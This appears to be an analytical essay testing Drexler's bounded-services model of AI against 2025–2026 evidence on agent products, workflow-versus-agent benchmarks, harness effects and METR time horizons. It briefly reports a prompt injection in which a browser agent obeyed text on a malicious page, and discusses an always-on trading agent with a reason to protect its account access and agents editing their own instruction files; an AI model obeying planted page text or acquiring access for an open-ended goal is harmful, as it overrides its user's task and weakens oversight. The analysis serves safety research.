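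Maxwell had argued that generality and goal-directedness are separate properties, so developers could put a general learning algorithm inside every service without making the services more like agents. Shah mostly agreed, so his forecast depends on incentives and wouldn't follow from the arrival of a general algorithm alone. It also requires that services leave valuable work undone. If customers could get everything they wanted by giving a general model one bounded task at a time, the economic motive he described wouldn't exist.

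### Who supplies the broad goal

Some people in the same discussion doubted that building an open-ended agent would take much extra engineering. The researcher Wei Dai asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them and give the pair internet access. Shah thought Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal. Its goal would depend on the user's request. This design allows some safeguards, such as inspecting the plan before it runs, but Dai was imagining a hurried builder who had removed the human-readable stage.

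The post *Tools want to become agents* reaches a related conclusion by considering how a tool makes plans. If someone asks an AI tool for the best plan that her resources allow, those resources include the AI itself. It may be more capable than anything else she has, so the best plan may well involve using it. Drexler could accept a plan that gives the AI a particular job, but a plan in which the AI keeps pursuing the original goal by whatever means it finds is a problem for him.

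Drexler preferred that people divide broad aims, such as curing cancer, into narrower tasks. Peter McCluskey, another participant, thought that the people in charge would probably also restrict access to the most powerful planning services. He noted that this depends on fairly responsible organizations developing those services well before anyone else does. He found that plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

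Even a responsible owner might be tempted to stop dividing up the work. The owner of one café can write every recipe and choose every supplier. With fifty cafés, she has to leave many of those decisions to managers, and if she invests in other people's companies, she may judge them mainly by their profits. She sets broader goals to save her attention, as the buyer of a money-maximizing agent does. She might still limit an AI manager's budget or methods, so delegation needn't lead to an unbounded goal.

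Theory can't establish how much control buyers would give agents. In the approval example, a different error rate or a less attentive reviewer reverses the result, and nobody could have derived those figures in 2019. Ngo and Shah were also making an empirical bet that removing the boundaries between services would gain more than developers lost in testing and control. Gwern's proof doesn't establish the size of an agent's advantage. Only evidence about buyers could show whether people who stop approving an agent's steps still want to choose its tasks.

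## Whether agent products are bounded services

An agent can work without a buyer approving each step and still have a task that ends. Whether agent products fit Drexler's model therefore depends on what people ask them to do and what carries over between requests. Drexler gives no checklist for identifying a bounded service, but his report describes enough distinguishing features to make one.

### Six questions

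Whether instrumental convergence applies depends on the scope of the agent's goal and on whether its run ends. Drexler points out that Bostrom's own version of the thesis seems to require that an agent's final goals "concern the future", but the goal of fixing a single bug does not.

Drexler's bounded objectives penalize a system for the computing it uses. A spending limit, which caps resources, is a cruder way to get some of the same effect.

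A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model outputs. If they stay fixed while the model is in use, the model isn't the self-modifying machine Drexler describes, however often its maker replaces it.

One test of whether an agent product is a bounded service is whether its memory persists from one task to the next. In his section on collusion, Drexler calls it natural to run fixed, memory-free copies of a system on separate problems, so that no decision draws on earlier ones. Without memory, a copy can't carry a plan from one problem to another.

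One question is how far the system can act on the world. Drexler observes that software need not act in an open world, and he warns that flexible action there brings special risks, such as disruptive industrial competition and political manipulation.

A product that is unbounded in one respect isn't necessarily an AGI agent. Self-driving cars act in the world, and a translation service could keep a customer's glossary for years without becoming dangerous. Memory and the ability to act in the world matter mostly when a system also has a goal that never finishes, because it would have a use for both in pursuing that goal.

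### Four products

The table applies these questions to four kinds of product. The coding session runs in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the cloud task runs in OpenAI's Codex, as OpenAI documented it at launch in 2025. The browser agent is Comet, from the search company Perplexity, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The index covers 30 prominent agents. The always-on assistant is the kind people can build with OpenClaw, which an owner leaves running with notes from earlier sessions and standing instructions. Many of the table's answers for this assistant depend on how each owner configures the software.

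| | Coding session | Cloud coding task | Browser agent | Always-on assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the goal limited? | Usually, to one request | Yes, to one task | Usually, to one errand | Only if the owner's instructions limit it |
| Does the run end? | Yes, typically within a minute | Yes, after 1–30 minutes at launch | Yes, but the user can't easily step in first | Each response ends, but the assistant stays on |
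| Are resources capped? | Varies by account | Partly, by the task's sandbox | Varies by account | Only if the owner sets a limit |
| Do the weights stay fixed? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the owner retrains the model |
| Does memory persist? | In the project's files | In the code and the instruction file | Varies by settings | Yes |
| How far can it act? | Files, commands and GitHub, with approval by default | Its sandbox, plus the internet if the user allows it | Websites and connected services, without stops for approval | Whatever files and accounts the owner connects |

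The answers about weights follow from the agent loop, which lengthens the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

Browser agents differ in when they ask for approval. ChatGPT agent asks before sensitive steps such as a purchase, whereas Comet carries on once the user has sent a request. Working on the open web also makes an agent's limited goal less secure. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat text on a malicious page as a command, so an attacker could replace the user's task with a different one.

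According to its *Further Details*, the AI Agent Index is a snapshot from December 31, 2025, and its researchers used public information without testing how the agents behaved. The index therefore shows what makers say their products allow, and usage data can add how people use them.

### How people run a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for agents that customers build on its programming interface (API), it could see only separate tool calls, of which it sampled 998,481. Claude labelled the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting it.

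The study measures run length by the duration of a turn, which starts when the model begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew quickly. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

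Anthropic noticed that the rise in turn length was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out. It concluded that models could already work alone for longer than users let them, and that growing trust, harder tasks and a better product might all have contributed to the rise. But turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and a turn may be long only because the model is stuck. Of the times people interrupted Claude, 17% were because it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

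Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product around ten times. Anthropic suggests that users stop approving every step and start watching for trouble. That sounds right, and it resembles Drexler's distinction between taking part in a process and monitoring it from outside. But an interruption rate counts only the problems that people caught or thought they had caught, and doesn't measure how closely they were watching the rest of the time.

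The model also returned decisions to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches. An agent that does this still leaves some of the larger choices to the user, at least when it stops at the right moments, and Anthropic says Claude Code may not.

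A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the API calls. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones such as writing a compiler, so people were less often involved when the agent had more to decide. These figures are upper bounds because Anthropic checked the labels and found that Claude had sometimes identified a human where there was none.

Only 0.8% of calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, but a long task is more likely to include one. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would make the true share of such runs lower. Anthropic can't calculate that share because it has no reliable way to join API calls into sessions. Its sample also gives extra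 weight to long coding jobs that edit files repeatedly, and software engineering made up nearly half of all calls, so the share of irreversible calls would be very different for an agent that mostly writes to customers.

Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. It reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Someone could reach that total through many short turns, so heavy use doesn't imply long runs.

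All of this evidence comes from Anthropic's descriptions of its own product and customers. The run-length data covers only interactive sessions, so it leaves out any agent that other software starts on a schedule. Some of the riskiest API activity may have been security testing, which Anthropic couldn't distinguish from real use.

### What companies put into production

Businesses that build agents for their own staff and customers seem to give them less autonomy. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 in that group who answered a question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most 10 before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

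In 16 of the 20 case studies, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but can't change the sequence. Many of these agents are closer to what Anthropic calls workflows. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and it confined the agent to a sandbox with strict automated checks.

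The teams chose these limits to make their agents more reliable. One agent that investigates technical incidents has read-only access to the live system, so it writes a report and an engineer makes the repair. Another has the same access rights as the employee using it. Research prototypes in the wider survey ran for many more steps, which suggests that builders reduced autonomy when real users were involved.

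This is good evidence that buyers value bounded services, but it doesn't show that they will always want such tight bounds. A company that adds a checkpoint because its agent makes mistakes has a reason to remove it when the mistakes stop. Pan and colleagues think human oversight could last as a deliberate design principle, but their data can't show whether it will, because it covers eight months in which reliability was still the main obstacle.

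Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas, and all participants described their own systems. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their sample also included many products built for one domain, which Staufer and colleagues excluded from the index, and this explains some of the contrast.

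The index has a fairly low bar for agency. One of its criteria is that an agent can pursue high-level objectives, such as "make money". In practice, the researchers looked for a product that could reliably make three tool calls by itself and accept a goal without step-by-step instructions. A bug-fixing agent easily meets that standard, so inclusion in the index isn't evidence that a product has open-ended goals.

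### Services with a loop inside, or something more

On one reading, an agent product is a service that runs a loop to complete a bounded task. Most Claude Code turns end within a minute or so, most of the surveyed production systems return to a person within ten steps, and the model doesn't change. The user sets a task, gets a result and decides what to do next, so Drexler's client and the service she receives are easy to identify.

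On the other reading, general models with broad permissions, memory and standing instructions are already more than bounded services in practice. Averages can't rule this out, since such systems could be a small share of all use. Staufer and colleagues identified six products whose agents can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involved while the task runs. Two of the six, IBM's watsonx and the automation platform n8n, were also among four products with no documented way to stop an agent.

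Anthropic's API data also contains standing assignments. Some agents regularly checked the health of computer systems, some watched email for urgent business messages, and some traded cryptocurrency for profit, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone had executed the trades. These groups averaged between 7.5 and 8.0 on a ten-point autonomy scale, where high scores mean an agent seems to operate independently.

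These assignments all continue indefinitely, but they create different incentives. Suppose two assistants run for a year on the same software with the same permissions. One checks an inbox every half hour and reports anything urgent. Its 9:00 check is complete whether or not there is another at 9:30, so the task doesn't reward it for securing its own future. Drexler counted similar chores, such as monitoring the quality of a service, as bounded tasks. The owner tells the other assistant to make as much money as it can from a trading account. More capital at 9:00 means larger profits at 9:30, and the assistant has a reason to protect its access to the account.

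Memory makes the difference larger. The trading assistant has to start each run from the current prices and balance unless it keeps notes, which let one run begin a plan that later runs continue. A series of short runs could then carry out a project with no end date, even though each run looks bounded in the logs.

The second reading is right about some possible uses of these products, but "always on" is a poor way to identify them. A better sign is a standing goal that gets easier to achieve as the agent gains money, access or time.

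This also shifts some control over an agent's bounds from developers to owners. Drexler's controls were mostly developers' decisions, such as a model's size, what it is trained on and what information it retains. The owner of an always-on assistant can turn a bounded chore into an open-ended goal with one sentence. If the assistant can edit its own notes and instruction files, it can also change its later behavior without changing its weights. This is a weak form of self-modification, far short of a machine redesigning its own intelligence, but it bypasses the central testing that Drexler expected.

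By these standards, coding sessions and cloud coding tasks are bounded services as shipped. Comet is too, though it has broad access and little supervision. Whether an always-on assistant is one depends more on its owner's instructions than on its maker's label.

### One model in many roles

The evidence supports Drexler's specialization claim less well. He expected substantially distinct systems to provide different services, but nearly all of the 30 indexed products rely on three families of general models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The main exceptions are products from Chinese developers, who run their own models. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which work with a company's customer data, use only OpenAI's models. Codex, which fixes software bugs, also uses OpenAI's models.

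Agent roles differ mostly in the software and instructions around the model. Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used an off-the-shelf model with no extra training for the job. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents had instructions shorter than 500 tokens, or about a page of text. A claims reviewer and a sales assistant can differ in little more than that page and their tools and permissions.

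Drexler argued that specialization is efficient because a model with unused abilities wastes computing power. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said the cost of running a powerful model was negligible compared with paying the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. They therefore had little reason to pay to remove abilities they didn't need. Specialization also had a drawback that Drexler left out of his argument. When a provider releases a better general model, a team that has fine-tuned the old one has to repeat the training, while a team that relies on prompts can often switch with less work.

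The evidence looks better for Drexler where speed or volume matters more. Three of the four teams with strict limits on response time had adjusted a model's weights. A team with a large volume of infrastructure maintenance had fine-tuned an open model to run on hardware the company already owned. Some scientific systems combined a chemistry model with a general one. These cases are very few, but they suggest that specialized models remain useful where general models are too slow or expensive, or lack the necessary expertise.

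The survey result that most favours Drexler, that 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, is weaker evidence than it looks because only 22 respondents answered the question. Some of the interviewed teams also used several models for a reason unrelated to specialization. A new version had broken their prompts, so they had to keep the old one running alongside it.

Drexler's own report describes an early sign of the consolidation, a Google translation system that handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a model built for one pair and came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Later multilingual systems did better than the earlier single-pair ones. Drexler still doubted that training one system on radically different tasks would bring a compelling advantage, because researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games. His doubt was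 reasonable given the evidence in 2018, but large language models later transferred skills much more widely.

Near the end of the report, Drexler describes services as tiles covering a space of tasks, with a more general model as a broader tile. This picture fits the outcome better because it allows for a few very broad tiles. Such tiles are compatible with the services model as a whole, but not with his forecast of substantially distinct systems. Services have stayed separate as products, but most of the separation he predicted between models hasn't appeared.

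This matters for safety because Drexler expected control to come partly from the abilities that systems lacked. An agent that updates customer records on a general model may have many abilities its job doesn't require, so its tools and permissions have to keep it from using them. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing for nine of the 30 products. They found no documented guardrails for nine, though some of these may have protections that their makers haven't described.

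Shared models also weaken the checks that Drexler wanted services to perform on one another. He relied on proposers and critics with different training, knowledge and objectives. A company can give two agents opposing instructions, but if both run on the same model, the critic may miss the same errors as the proposer. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used a model to judge an agent's output also had people review some of the results.

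## Technical comparisons of agents with fixed workflows

Most of the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had set the order of steps in advance. Usage data can't show whether an agent would have done better, because a company that runs a workflow rarely tests an agent on the same jobs. An experiment could test this by running one model on the same tasks as both a workflow and an agent, with the same tools, information and budget. Every run would be repeated, since a model's output varies between attempts. Any remaining difference in performance would come from whether the developers or the model chose the steps.

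It is hard to compare agents with fixed workflows fairly. A workflow might use its budget for forty short attempts and an agent for one long attempt, so equal spending doesn't mean equal treatment. Developers also build each system separately and may do a better job on one of them. All the published comparisons below fall short of a fully fair test in some way.

### Coding agents on SWE-bench

In SWE-bench, the benchmark with the longest history, a system receives the text of a real issue and the project's code, and must produce a patch that passes tests it hasn't seen. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that language models are a new kind of software user and need interfaces built for them. Their agent ran in a loop, with simple commands for browsing, viewing and editing files. It scored 12.29% on the full test set, the best result at the time, according to Princeton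 University's project page.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether anyone needed the loop. Their pipeline always goes through the same three phases:

1. Locating the fault. The model reads the issue and a tree of file names and lists suspicious files, while a similarity search suggests others. For the top three files, the model sees only the headers of classes and functions and picks the relevant ones. It then reads their code and names the places to edit.
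2. Repair. The model produces four sets of edit locations and ten patches for each set, or 40 patches in all.
3. Checking. The model writes tests that should reproduce the bug. Ordinary code runs these and the project's existing tests on the patches, discards the weaker ones and submits the patch that occurs most often among the rest.

On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, Agentless, a fixed pipeline, solved 32.00% with GPT-4o at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, which runs the model in a loop, solved 18.33% with the same model at $2.53 per task. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $2.19 per solved issue for Agentless and $13.80 for SWE-agent. OpenAI used Agentless to present the coding results of GPT-4o and its o1 models.

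The compared systems use the same model but differ in much more than control over the steps. Agentless chooses among 40 patches, which a loop could also do. Other loops came much closer to Agentless than SWE-agent did. With GPT-4o, AutoCodeRover-v2 solved 30.67% of issues, and Moatless solved 24.67% at $0.14 per task, or about $0.57 per solved issue, a quarter of Agentless's cost. SWE-agent was therefore expensive partly because of its design, and its cost is weak evidence about loops in general. Xia and colleagues also took the rival scores from leaderboards and other papers without rerunning the systems.

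They attributed the result to models misusing tools, wandering when they had too many possible actions, and failing to discard misleading feedback. Over 30 or 40 turns, one wrong step could spoil the rest. These are weaknesses of 2024 models, and a better model might not have them.

The team behind SWE-agent later tried a much simpler loop, which gives the model a command line and the problem but no special tools. According to the project's own description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the agent takes about 100 lines of Python and reached 74% with Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened for quality. The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model in this loop to compare them, because it adds so little to the model. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% in the same loop on September 1, 2026, at $1.29 per task.

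With strong models, a very simple agent loop does well, and much of the scaffolding that developers built in 2024 looks unnecessary. But the leaderboard includes no fixed pipeline for comparison, so it doesn't show what Agentless would score with Claude Opus 5 or how much less it would cost.

The benchmark has also lost credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's tasks. A system that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of those with faulty tests. That is easier to explain if the model had been trained on the published fixes. Vals AI now marks the benchmark as archived. DeepSWE, a newer benchmark that Epoch AI follows, uses tasks written from scratch, but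 all of its current entries run through mini-SWE-agent, so it doesn't compare arrangements either.

### Comparisons on newer tasks

The 2026 study closest to the ideal experiment is *HALO*, on nanophotonics, the design of very small structures that control light. It compares a fixed workflow with two autonomous agents, one of which can write its own code, across several models. The coding agent achieved the highest success rate, 79.8%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Gemini models, its rate rose from 32.3% on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash to 68.8% on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But the fixed workflow beat both agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Freedom to choose steps seems to help only when the model is good enough to use it, which would also explain the SWE-bench history.

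The workflow produced far more successful designs per token with every model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it produced 2.327 per million tokens, against 0.604 for the coding agent. All three arrangements had the same limits on time and design rounds, but the agents could take different numbers of actions within a round, so some of their advantage may come from extra work.

Fixed steps can also raise success rates. *StructureClaw* (2026) tests nine models on 50 structural engineering scenarios, three times each. A generic mode completed 22.0% of attempts, and a configuration with a structured engineering workflow completed 82.9%. The generic mode produced the right kind of file in 87.0% of attempts but described the structure faithfully in only 25.0%. The workflow succeeded on all three attempts in 67.3% of cases, compared with 14.0% for the generic mode. The workflow also included engineering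 guidance and automatic checks, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of fixed routing, so an agent with the same guidance and checks might close much of the gap.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) reports a more surprising result on computer use, where one might expect an agent loop to be essential because screens change unpredictably. Its system puts the loops and required steps in ordinary code and calls the model only for judgements within a step. It scored 86.8% on three parts of OSWorld, compared with 80.4% for the best earlier system. With the steps in code, the model can't skip a required one or end the task too early. However, the six-point lead may not be due to the fixed steps, because the developers built their system for those three parts of the benchmark and the rival systems used different models.

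Systems that combine agents with fixed workflows have had mixed results. *ControlScope* (2026) tested a fixed workflow that a second model could revise while it ran. The workflow solved 13 of 20 tasks without revision, 15 or 16 with a reviewer that reasoned at length, and between 10 and 13 with a faster reviewer. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) added a separate model to an agent loop to make certain decisions, which raised costs without improving success on 21 tasks. Samples this small could easily hide a modest benefit or harm.

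### Training models to act

Since 2024, developers have changed the models as well as the code around them. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from pipelines to "model-native" agents. Let π be the model's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In a pipeline, the system's action is *f*(π), where *f* is the code that people wrote to constrain and combine the model's outputs. In a model-native agent, the agent's policy is π itself.

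Reinforcement learning made this possible because it requires only tasks and a way to score the outcome. Training a model by imitation requires examples of whole jobs done well, including every search and correction, and few such records exist. One reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. For example, if a model tries to fix a bug eight times and two patches pass the tests, with a pass earning 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempts are 0.75 above average and the failed ones 0.25 below it. Usually after rescaling these differences, training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

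Over many tasks, the model can learn steps that a programmer would once have written into the pipeline, such as searching before editing or rerunning the tests after a change. Sang and colleagues describe the same shift from programmed to learned behavior in planning, tool use and memory, with some models learning when to store or retrieve information. Google's first Deep Research agent followed an engineered pipeline for its searches and report, while OpenAI trained its version to develop the research strategy itself.

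A sequence of steps is harder to inspect once it moves from code into a model's weights. A programmer can read the three phases of Agentless, test each one and change their order, whereas a trained model only tends to follow the same sequence. Training also needs a score that measures the right thing, and Sang and colleagues warn that rewarding outcomes alone may reinforce lucky guesses and make a research agent's fabrications worse.

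In section 17 of his report, Drexler argued that end-to-end reinforcement learning is compatible with the services model and fits naturally into systems of differentiated components. The new training fits the services model in most respects. Its tasks end, the developer trains the model centrally, and the weights stay fixed once the product is in use. Learning to take a hundred actions to make a test pass doesn't give a model an open-ended goal.

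The fit is poorer where Drexler mentions differentiated components. Planning, tool use and memory used to be separate parts of a pipeline, but training has merged much of them into one model, the kind of integration Shah had predicted. The merged model still works with search engines, compilers and other separate services, and Drexler could cite this in reply. But on this reading section 17 would be compatible with almost any amount of integration, so its consistency with these agents isn't much evidence for the forecast.

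### One model, two harnesses

Even a model trained to act depends heavily on the code around it, called a harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score takes into account how many actions the player uses compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best scores on the same set of games were 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

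The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses a long history when space runs out. The amount of reasoning that each run allowed made far less difference in the second harness:

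| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used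 about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible because it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available.

Both Astra scores are valid for different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and the adapter is closer to how customers use Astra. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point about the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness.

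The model chose its own moves in both harnesses, but changing what it could remember made a difference of about 36 points at maximum effort. That is larger than the gaps in several of the experiments above. Unless an experimenter matches memory as carefully as the model and the budget, a lead of ten or twenty points for a loop or a pipeline could come from something other than who controls the steps.

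ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more elaborate setup where it could execute code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols. In effect, it was building its own workflow. Once such a program exists, the model no longer has to choose every move, which may partly explain why the agent that could write code freely did so well in *HALO*.

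### One agent or several

Drexler's model relies on many systems working together, so coordination overhead matters to it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers. In a centralized team, an orchestrating agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralized team, the agents debate. A hybrid team combines the centralized and decentralized approaches. The study covers 260 combinations of model, team type and benchmark.

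| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Relative change with a team |
|---|---:|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% (centralized), +2% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

The average change was −0.3%, but the changes varied enormously. A financial question splits easily into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In Minecraft, a single agent making a wall looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts it. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and used much of its budget on messages about them.

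Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because it depends on an estimate of the effect of team size that they couldn't distinguish from zero, and two rows of the table don't fit it well. Debating agents did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was well above 45%, and centralized teams did worse on command-line tasks, where it was below 45%. Their full statistical model still correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for random choice.

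Teams also needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to match its performance. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent on web development tasks was lowest with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as agents joined, however, so a team of eight did not use the fewest tokens overall.

These results cast doubt on Drexler's assumption that services can combine without losing efficiency when the steps of a task depend closely on one another. They are weaker evidence against it than they seem, though, because the teams consisted of general models with a shared budget. Drexler's services would have had different training and skills, and the gains from specialization might offset the overhead of exchanging messages.

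### When the loop is worth its cost

The case for an agent loop is strongest when each result changes what should happen next and the model is strong enough to respond well, as in debugging or unfamiliar games. Fixed code is more reliable when the required steps are known and missing one ruins the result, as in structural engineering. Some tasks hardly need either. Schneider (2025) counts models that reason at length as agentic, and notes in *Generative to Agentic AI* that they have brought only minor improvements in translation. Translation, Drexler's standard example of a service, is therefore still a task where an agent adds little.

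Buyers can also combine workflows and agents. Suppose a workflow costs $1 per task and solves 60%, while an agent costs $4 and solves 80%. If an automatic check can recognize a correct result, the buyer can run the workflow first and send only its failures to the agent. The average cost is $1 + 0.4 × $4 = $2.60 per task, and the combination solves at least as many tasks as the agent alone, because the agent still tries every task the workflow fails. Without a reliable check, the buyer can't tell which tasks to send to the agent, and much of this saving disappears.

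None of these comparisons included an AGI agent. Every system had fixed weights and worked on an assigned task. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI and described the games as having closed-ended rules and goals. The comparisons are between kinds of bounded service, so they are not evidence for or against the value claim, whether the loop or the pipeline does better.

An experimenter could test that claim by giving the same strong model the same resources for several months in two arrangements. In one, people would assign it a series of bounded design tasks. In the other, it would have a standing goal, such as making a design business profitable, and would choose its own tasks and perhaps retrain itself. The result would count against Drexler's forecast if the second arrangement earned substantially more, even after accounting for the cost of people's time in the first.

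## Measurements of what agents can do unaided

By 2026, a strong model running in a simple loop was solving coding tasks that elaborate systems had failed two years earlier. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from the models. The best-known measure of this improvement comes from METR, a non-profit organization in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, proposed rating each model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

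### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do its tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

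An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs and the fitting process chooses *h* and *k*. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *k*, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

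METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, corrects some common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person new to the project, not how long the agent works. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so long horizons are compatible with the short turns that Anthropic found in Claude Code. The agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

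### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The journalist Timothy B. Lee traces METR's estimates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

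Few buyers would be happy with an agent that fails half the time. According to the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart gives Mythos Preview a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% reliability. If its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, then *k* is 1, and the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. On that curve, the agent would complete 94% of one-hour tasks but would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks. But it suggests why people still check the work of an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

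The recent estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and there were few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Two outside statisticians have tested whether the growth holds under different assumptions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a practice that might change the doubling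 time.

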